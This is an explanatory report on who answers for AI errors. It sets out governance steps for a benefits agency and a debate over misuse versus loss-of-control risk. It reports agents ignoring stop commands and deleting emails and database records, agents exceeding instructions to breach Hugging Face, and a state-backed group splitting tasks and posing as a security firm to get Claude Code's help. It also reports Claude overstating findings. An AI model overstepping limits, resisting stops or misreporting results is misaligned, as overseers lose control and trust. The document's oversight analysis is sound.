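Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* presents *The Adaptive Advantage*, a survey that the Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective published in October 2026. Its respondents included more than 1,000 business leaders, from managers to company owners. The researchers asked who should answer for a consequential error by an AI system. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter of the leaders chose the employee using the system, about a quarter chose that employee's manager, and about a quarter chose the company's risk team. About 10 per cent chose the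 vendor, and about as many were unsure.

The leaders work at different companies, so the split doesn't prove that any one company is confused. But Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is accountable, their most common answer is that they have never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* Staff may not know either. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that a third of the 2,025 office workers surveyed by the software company Asana in 2025 had no idea whom to contact about an AI problem.

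The benefits agency could prevent most of this confusion in seven steps.

### 1. Name an owner who can stop the system

The owner is one person who answers for the system and can suspend it without asking permission. At the agency this could be the head of benefits, with a deputy to cover absences. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*

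A committee is a poor owner of a decision because each member can say that the others made it. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that in a survey of 108 executives and board members by the consultancy Pearl Meyer, 32 per cent of the executives said top management as a group was accountable for AI strategy. Another 27 per cent pointed to individual business leaders, and 22 per cent to the level below top management.

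An organisation can also name an owner just to have someone to blame. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were held accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, according to *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don’t fully control* (2026). SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that the rule "somebody has to own the agent" can push blame onto an employee who approved a system but had little power to stop it.

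A drill can show whether the owner controls the system. Someone asks the head of benefits to suspend it on an ordinary working day and times how long that takes. If he has to ask the IT director first, the IT director controls the system and should be its owner. The drill should also confirm that the system stops. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta whose AI agent began deleting her emails. The agent kept deleting them after several stop commands, and she had to end the process by hand.

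Drills cost some time. If the agency handles 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day, half an hour's suspension delays about 60 of them.

### 2. Write down who set the objective and threshold

Before launch, the owner signs a dated document that states what the system is for, which threshold it uses, who chose that threshold, and what happens to the people it flags. The document should also give the expected number of errors. For the fraud model with the high threshold, the owner would accept in writing that it will flag about 98 honest people and miss about 80 frauds in every 10,000 claims.

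Such a document is of little use if someone writes it after the first complaint, or if it records only that "the project board agreed". It can also go out of date unnoticed, for example if a supplier's update changes the scores so that the same threshold flags twice as many people. Each update therefore needs a new signature.

Waiting for signatures slows every change, which is a problem when the system is doing harm. The agency can let any manager pause refusals immediately but require the owner's signature to restart them. An owner who restarts them after a warning has then made that decision under their own name.

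### 3. Limit what the system may do alone

In the Wharton survey, 48 per cent of managers said a person had to approve the AI's work before it took effect. Another 35 per cent used AI only for suggestions or drafts, and 17 per cent let it act alone with monitoring or spot checks.

A system usually needs different levels of human oversight for different decisions. In ITPro's example, an agent that handles invoices might settle small discrepancies by itself and pass unusual ones to a person. Any change to a supplier's bank details would go through a separate check that the agent can't influence. At the benefits agency, the software could be allowed to approve claims by itself but never to refuse them.

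Limits on quantity matter as well. Entrepreneur describes an American retailer whose employee made a mistake in an AI system's instructions. It sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours, or over 3,000 an hour. If the retailer had required someone to look at a sample after the first 200 messages, the system would have paused within four minutes. (The story comes from a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees, and she didn't name the retailer.)

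Approving each action separately can fail even if the person reads every request. Huang points out that a log might show 47 approvals without showing where the approved actions were leading. An investor building a database with a Replit coding agent had set limits in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives. A limit on the total result, such as "no more than ten deletions a day", would catch a series of steps that each look harmless.

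Limits on what a system can do without a person's approval also delay legitimate large jobs. An organisation can reduce the delay by setting tight limits only on actions that are hard to reverse.

### 4. Staff the review

Suppose two officers, each working eight hours, review 1,000 cases a day between them. They have about 58 seconds for each case. If a proper check takes six minutes, 1,000 cases require 100 hours of work a day, so the agency needs at least 13 reviewers.

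Even 13 officers would be too few in practice, because officers take breaks, attend meetings and fall ill. If each spends six hours a day on cases, the agency needs 17.

An agency that can't afford this has to review fewer cases, not review them faster. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 cases are refusals.

| What people check | Cases a day | Hours needed | Reviewers, at eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
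| Every case | 1,000 | 100 | 13 |
| Refusals only | 300 | 30 | 4 |
| As many as two people can check properly | 160 | 16 | 2 |

Checking only refusals would miss claims that the software approved for too little money, so reviewers should also check a random sample of approvals. If the agency requires full checks of all 300 daily refusals but employs only two reviewers, the backlog grows by 140 cases a day. After four five-day weeks, 2,800 tenants would be waiting.

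Checking an AI tool's output with a second AI tool doesn't make a person responsible for the decision. In a survey of British business leaders by the research company GWI, 36 per cent said they used this kind of check, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. The second tool may catch some mistakes, but it could repeat others if it relies on the same wrong data.

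Senior reviewers may be no more sceptical of AI than junior ones. In a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of employees (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). These are self-reports, so the agency should test its reviewers before choosing them by rank.

#### Testing reviewers with known errors

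Reviewers need enough time, information, training, authority and protection from penalties, but these don't guarantee a good review. The agency can measure how often reviewers catch errors by inserting cases with known errors into the ordinary queue.

Suppose a test team invents 50 claims that the software appears to have wrongly refused. Some have the wrong earnings, some omit a child and some apply last year's income limit. The team adds five a day to the reviewers' caseload for ten days and ensures that none can lead to a real payment or letter. Reviewers know that tests happen, but not when they happen or which cases are tests.

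If they catch 10 of the 50, their detection rate is 20 per cent. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 33 per cent, but even at 33 per cent, approval is weak protection. If the software wrongly refuses 40 real tenants a day, reviewers who catch 20 per cent of errors will correct eight refusals and sign the other 32.

The team should then look for the cause, which it can do by repeating the test with 50 new errors and six minutes for each case. If reviewers now catch 40, the agency's staffing was the problem. If they still catch about 10, the screen may leave out information they need, or nobody has taught them how the software fails. The team should also count how many correct decisions reviewers reverse, because a reviewer who rejects every decision would catch all 50 errors.

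These tests are also more informative than the override rate. Reviewers who catch 45 of 50 inserted errors are doing their job even if they approve 99 per cent of an AI system's proposals, a rate that Hvizdalova says probably makes them a rubber stamp.

The test can mislead if the inserted errors are too easy to spot, or if managers warn staff that a test is coming. It can also do harm if managers use a poor result to discipline reviewers who had 57.6 seconds to review each case.

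### 5. Keep records of versions, outputs and overrides

For every case, the agency should save the software version, the threshold, the input data, the output, what the reviewer saw and what the reviewer decided. The supplier may hold some of these records, so the contract should require it to keep them and hand them over.

Many organisations seem unready for an inquiry. In a poll by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, only 43 per cent of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

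Records fail less obviously when reviewers use stock phrases. Whether he agrees or disagrees, the officer should write a short reason of his own. If each reason takes 20 seconds, 1,000 cases a day add about five and a half hours of work, which is most of one reviewer's working day.

The agency can check its records by picking an old refusal at random every few months. Someone from another department then tries to find out who decided it, using only the files.

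### 6. Offer an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision

The tenant should be able to reach an official who did not sign the refusal and who can read new documents and change the result that day. The refusal letter should give that official's contact details, unlike the Robodebt letters, which left out the compliance division's telephone number.

An appeal is pointless if the official only reruns the same software on the same data. Even a successful appeal may help only the person who made it. Robodebt's officials corrected the debts that tribunals had set aside but kept using the same method. After each successful appeal, the owner should search for other cases with the same error and reopen them without waiting for those tenants to complain.

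If tenants appeal 5 per cent of the 300 daily refusals and each appeal takes half an hour, the agency needs seven and a half hours of staff time a day, or about one more official. A very low number of appeals could mean that tenants don't know they can appeal.

### 7. Report failures

Staff need a way to report errors that doesn't depend on the owner alone. The lender's analyst sent her warning to the head of lending, who had a reason to keep the model running. The warning would have been much harder to ignore if a copy had gone to the audit committee. The organisation should also report errors to the people affected and to any regulator that requires it.

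Reporting doesn't help if nobody acts on it. IBM surveyed more than 3,000 business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 98 per cent had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Eighty per cent said an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40 per cent of those organisations planned to change their AI policies in response, according to TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*. Some incidents may not have called for a new policy, but a board that changes nothing has still made a decision and should record its reasons.

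Open reporting produces false alarms, and each may stop the system for hours. Managers who punish people for false alarms will soon get fewer reports of real problems too.

### Do these measures work?

Most of the surveys from 2025 and 2026 count how many organisations have taken such steps but don't measure whether the steps reduced harm. In the Wharton survey, 58 per cent of organisations with a designated chief AI officer reported strong returns on AI, compared with 24 per cent of those that gave the job to an existing executive, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). But strong returns don't show that decisions were fair, and companies already doing well with AI may be more likely to create the post.

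An experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University gives better evidence about review. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports that her team gave 1,261 managers 20 minutes to check up to five documents with planted errors. The team told some managers that the documents were written by an AI tool, some that they were by a colleague called Alex, and others that they were by an AI team member called Alex-3. The researchers counted 813 responses as reliable.

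The label made little difference overall, but managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee checked Alex-3's work 16 per cent less intensively than the unnamed tool's. This result comes from a subgroup, so it is less certain than the overall one. Still, giving the software a human name seems to bring no benefit that would justify the risk.

Cost had a larger effect. Among managers who thought a tool had written the documents, 98 per cent asked for a second review when it was free and 45 per cent when it wasn't. A benefits agency should therefore not count the time a second review takes against an officer's daily target.

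Attacks fell sharply when OpenAI reran its hacking test with commercial settings. This is some evidence that supports limiting what a system may do, but an AI agent in a hacking test is very different from software that assesses benefits.

Experts disagree about how much of this needs to be new. In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reported that 69 per cent of its panel agreed that holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches. The 25 per cent who disagreed thought organisations could adapt their existing methods, and worried that treating AI as exceptional would distract from holding people accountable. The seven steps mostly support the minority view, since a bank that requires two signatures on a large payment already uses several of them. The difference now is volume, because one faulty instruction can reach 18,000 customers in a morning.

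An agency can test whether its own review works without waiting for researchers. It can insert 50 known errors before it hires more reviewers and another 50 afterwards, then publish both results.

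## Weighing human misuse against other AI risks

The benefits agency has one system to worry about, but a regulator that supervises thousands has to choose which kinds of harm to spend its money and inspectors on. The priority claim would make that choice fairly easy. If people who manipulate AI for their own ends are the main near-term risk, the regulator can address the systems' own behaviour later.

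### Sorting the harms

| Type of harm | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Someone used or altered the system to do harm, or to gain at other people's expense | Spies use a coding agent to break into companies |
| Careless deployment | Nobody wanted the harm, but someone neglected a reasonable precaution | A lender never checks a sample of its refusals |
| Unwanted system behaviour | The system did something that nobody asked for or chose | An agent deletes files it was supposed to keep |
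| Effects on society | Many separate uses add up to a harm that no single decision caused | A few companies come to control what most people read |

The priority claim compares deliberate misuse with unwanted system behaviour. It leaves out careless deployment and effects on society, although either could do more damage than the two risks it compares.

Many events belong in more than one row. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses similar categories but warns that they are only for explanation and that future harms will probably mix them. For example, The Indian Express' *AI’s real danger is not the future* describes a recent accident at a project in Bengaluru, India, that records historic inscriptions. The project was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clear temporary files when a misplaced quotation mark or similar error turned a routine command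 into one that deleted the project's records. The agent took four minutes to recognise what was happening, and its own safety system blocked it twice when it tried to stop the command. The project lost about 15 per cent of its records.

In the Bengaluru case, the agent made the error and nobody misused anything, but the project is now spending 1.5 million rupees on better backups, which suggests that the old ones were inadequate. An investigator can sort a case like this by asking, for each factor, whether the harm would still have happened without it. The Hugging Face breach, for example, would not have happened if the agents had kept to their instructions, or if OpenAI's staff had left the test switched off. Both factors were necessary, so a database that allows only one label per event will leave out part of the explanation.

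Misuse's share of AI harm also depends on how the word is defined. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) counts both intentional harm and reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse. Suppose a regulator sorts 100 harmful events by main cause and finds 30 cases of deliberate misuse, 55 of carelessness and 15 of unwanted system behaviour. Misuse accounts for 30 per cent of the events if only deliberate cases count, but up to 85 per cent on the Center's definition. Someone could make misuse look like the priority just by choosing the wider definition.

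### The case for putting human conduct first

Several well-known defenders of the claim are talking about corporate conduct in general. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023), an AI research institute. They objected that the letter was about imaginary "powerful digital minds", while the real harms came from people and corporations. Their examples were exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wrote that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

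One of them, Margaret Mitchell, explained the urgency in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Most of these harms do not involve anyone manipulating an AI system's outputs. A company that underpays the people who filter its training data is behaving badly, but it isn't manipulating the model's outputs. The statement therefore supports the claim that human conduct is the main source of harm much more than it supports the narrower claim that manipulation is.

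In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender, who also co-wrote the statement, and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further. They treat "AI" as largely a marketing term, and predictions of catastrophe as another kind of hype that makes the products seem more powerful than they are. Events have weakened their argument about capability. By July 2026, AI agents could find an unknown flaw in OpenAI's network and break into another company. But Bender and Hanna's complaints about labour and surveillance don't depend on how capable the systems are.

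The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take AI's capabilities more seriously. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people remained in control. They described AI as a tool that people can and should control, and argued that controlling it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

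*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, contains Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument for worrying about misuse. Employers are slow to adopt AI because they have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, which gives workers time to adjust. Attackers can skip these steps, so the risk depends on whether a new capability helps them more than it helps defenders. For years, software that finds security flaws far faster than humans can has been freely available, and on balance it has helped defenders, who know their own systems best. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might give attackers the advantage for a time, especially against schools, hospitals and power grids.

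They also want different policies from the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, who would put the burden of safety on the companies that build and deploy AI. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting what companies can release punishes them for other people's crimes and would delay misuse by a few months at most, because freely downloadable models soon catch up. They would rather strengthen defenses against attacks. To prevent a biological attack, for example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, since an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as information.

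Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position after the Hugging Face breach. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI's hacking skills could improve. They still regard the incidents as mainly a failure of security. They think known methods would have prevented the breach, but that the problem of controlling more capable agents is still unsolved and needs investment.

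They are far from claiming that only the people using AI are dangerous, but some critics of the industry still find their position too reassuring. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Watters (2026) rejects the label "normal" altogether.

### The case against putting misuse first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned from a large international group of experts, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society, and does not give misuse priority. It also gives little support for putting loss of control first, because it judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control permanently.

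Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the danger is now much closer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Amodei argues that a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

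If he is right, loss of control is a near-term risk. But his figure reflects a personal worry rather than a calculation, and his company sells the technology whose power he describes. If nothing close to what he forecast has happened by September 2027, and companies have not made their agents much safer in the meantime, his estimate will have been too alarming.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that both risks depend heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. Safeguards affect whether criminals can misuse a model, and careful training affects whether the model stays under control. Amodei therefore accepts part of the control claim but rejects the priority claim.

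In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Their request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

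The letter's 1,171 signatories have different worries, so their signatures don't show that they all put loss of control ahead of misuse. In the comments published with the letter, Dawn Song of Meta worries about large-scale cyberattacks, while Leo Gao of OpenAI fears a runaway process in which AI builds better AI. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, mentions both misuse and misalignment. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who also disagree about the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing progress might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

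Other researchers object to treating loss of control as a separate problem for later. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, rejects both giving risks less priority by labeling them "speculative" and waiting until a risk is immediate before preparing for it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply "indications and warning", a term from intelligence work, to loss of control.

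Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "loss of control". In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss it at length don't first define control. The phrase is as ambiguous as "rogue". The agents that attacked Hugging Face exceeded their instructions, but OpenAI could still shut them down. According to the Indian Express, there is also little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

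Some researchers worry about both human misuse and misalignment. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* points out that several prominent researchers who work mainly on misalignment consider AI-enabled surveillance one of the most important near-term risks.

### A spying campaign that used Claude

The best-documented case of serious misuse is probably the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025. The company said a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. China denied involvement.

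According to Anthropic, the operators chose the targets and built a system that used Claude to attack them. They split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told Claude it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack.

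This is strong evidence that misuse is a present danger. People wanted the harm, chose the victims and lied to the model to get its help. But the campaign was only possible on this scale because Claude could carry out long series of actions with little supervision. The same ability makes an agent more dangerous when it goes beyond its instructions.

The case also includes unwanted system behaviour, though this time it hindered the attackers. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

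Anthropic is the main source for this account. Some security specialists complained that it had not published the technical details other organisations would need to check the account or look for the same attackers. Disclosing the campaign made the company look vigilant, and it also had reason to stress how much Claude had done. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent deserves more caution than the basic claim that spies used the product, which Anthropic had little reason to invent.

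### What incident counts leave out

Incident databases cover more than single cases, but a rising count does not show that AI has become more dangerous to use. Stanford University's AI Index, drawing on the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. If people used AI twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, incidents per use fell by 22 per cent.

The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, which cover some kinds of harm more than others. A fake video of a politician is public, obviously involves AI and makes a good story. A tenant who is wrongly refused may never learn that software was involved. Databases are therefore likely to overstate the share of harm from visible misuse and understate the share from careless deployment. Successful spying is missing too, since neither the spies nor their victims are likely to publicise it.

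Companies that look for unwanted system behaviour often learn of it before anyone else does. After the Hugging Face breach, other AI developers found incidents of their own that they had missed. The number of known cases rose partly because people had started looking, so nobody can calculate a trend from it.

A count of incidents also ignores their size. Robodebt, which left the government owing refunds to hundreds of thousands of people, would count as one incident, and so would a fake photograph that fooled a few hundred. Some databases might leave Robodebt out altogether because it did not use machine learning. Even the basic facts can be unreliable, as in the OECD's entry on the Minab school.

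A regulator can use these databases to find examples and spot types of harm it had overlooked, but not to decide whether human misuse should take priority over other AI risks.

### How the ranking depends on the weights

Even complete records wouldn't settle the ranking, because people disagree about how much weight to give to rare disasters. The figures below are invented.

| Type of harm | Events a year | Usual loss per event | Usual loss a year | Worst outcome |
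|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless deployment | 5,000 | $10,000 | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Deliberate misuse | 1,000 | $200,000 | $200 million | $20 billion |
| Unwanted system behaviour | 100 | $50,000 | $5 million | $500 billion |

Careless deployment comes first by number of events, deliberate misuse by usual yearly loss, and unwanted system behaviour by worst outcome. Three regulators could read the same table and each reach a different conclusion without making a mistake. (The table leaves out effects on society, which don't come as separate events. That is another reason why people overlook them.)

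One way to combine the columns is to multiply each worst outcome by the chance that it will happen in a given year, then add the usual loss. If the chance is 1 per cent for misuse, its worst outcome adds an average of $200 million a year, for a total of $400 million. Careless deployment, also at 1 per cent, comes to $60 million. Unwanted system behaviour overtakes misuse if the yearly chance of its worst outcome is more than:

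($400 million − $5 million) ÷ $500 billion = 0.079 per cent, or about 1 in 1,270

Nobody can measure a chance that small from experience. The probability of getting through ten years without the disaster would be 99.6 per cent if the chance were half as large, and 98.4 per cent if it were twice as large. A regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without the disaster about which risk deserved more money.

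This is why the two sides find it so hard to persuade each other. Setting speculative risks aside in effect leaves out the $500 billion, but including it requires a probability that no record can confirm. The invented worst outcome for misuse is also open to dispute. Someone who expects AI to help terrorists start a pandemic would enter a much larger number, and misuse might then rank first by worst outcome too.

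A total in dollars doesn't show who suffers. A tenant who loses $10,000 may lose her home, while a bank can absorb a loss of $200,000. A regulator whose job is to protect poor people could reasonably prioritize careless deployment over misuse, even if misuse costs more in total.

Some spending is worthwhile whichever risk is greater. A hospital that repairs its security flaws is better protected against both foreign spies and a stray AI agent from a company's test. Other measures help with only one risk. Filters that refuse criminals' requests help against misuse, but they did not prevent the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had switched them off for the test.

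A measure that reduces one risk can also increase another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on overlapping scenarios that include catastrophic misuse, opposes broad restrictions that would leave only a few people in control of advanced AI. Such restrictions might keep it away from terrorists but give those few too much power over everyone else. The essay favours narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks.

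### Does talk of autonomy protect companies?

Critics of the industry argue that warnings about uncontrollable AI distract from what companies are doing now. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express, "Catastrophic framing relocates regulation into the future tense." She added that if only the builders of a technology seem able to understand it, they also get to define its risks. The newspaper's opinions editor similarly argues in *AI’s dangers are real. But are we asking the right questions?* that a fixation on apocalypse hides how people use and abuse AI.

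This can happen. The outside investigation at OpenAI, for example, left out the company's safeguards. But the alarm over the breach also led to official inquiries and a Senate bill. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are not alarmists, credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies.

The best way to judge a warning is by what its author proposes to do about it. A call for society to "prepare for superintelligence" requires nothing of any company, but in his September essay Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anyone can check whether Anthropic does this, and the evaluators will see the company's conduct as well as its models.

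The opposite slogan, that AI is "only a tool", can also mislead. It is true in that companies remain responsible for what they build, but people often take it to mean that any harm must be the user's fault. In Bengaluru, that would put all the blame on the heritage project, even though the agent wrote the faulty command and its safety system blocked the attempt to stop it. Investigators who stopped at the user would never ask Anthropic to fix either fault. A government that believed the slogan might also see no reason to pay for research on controlling agents.

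One can deny that AI systems are going rogue and still think they pose risks, as Archer and Suhendra (2026) do in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*.

Molnar observes that companies use both slogans, depending on the harm. She says they describe the system as autonomous and surprising after a spectacular public failure, but as a tool that somebody used wrongly after an ordinary one. An investigator can test this by comparing a company's advertising, incident reports and customer contracts. If the company advertises that its agent can work for days without supervision, and its lawyers then call it a tool that the customer should have watched, the investigator should ask which description the engineers relied on when they decided how much monitoring to build in.
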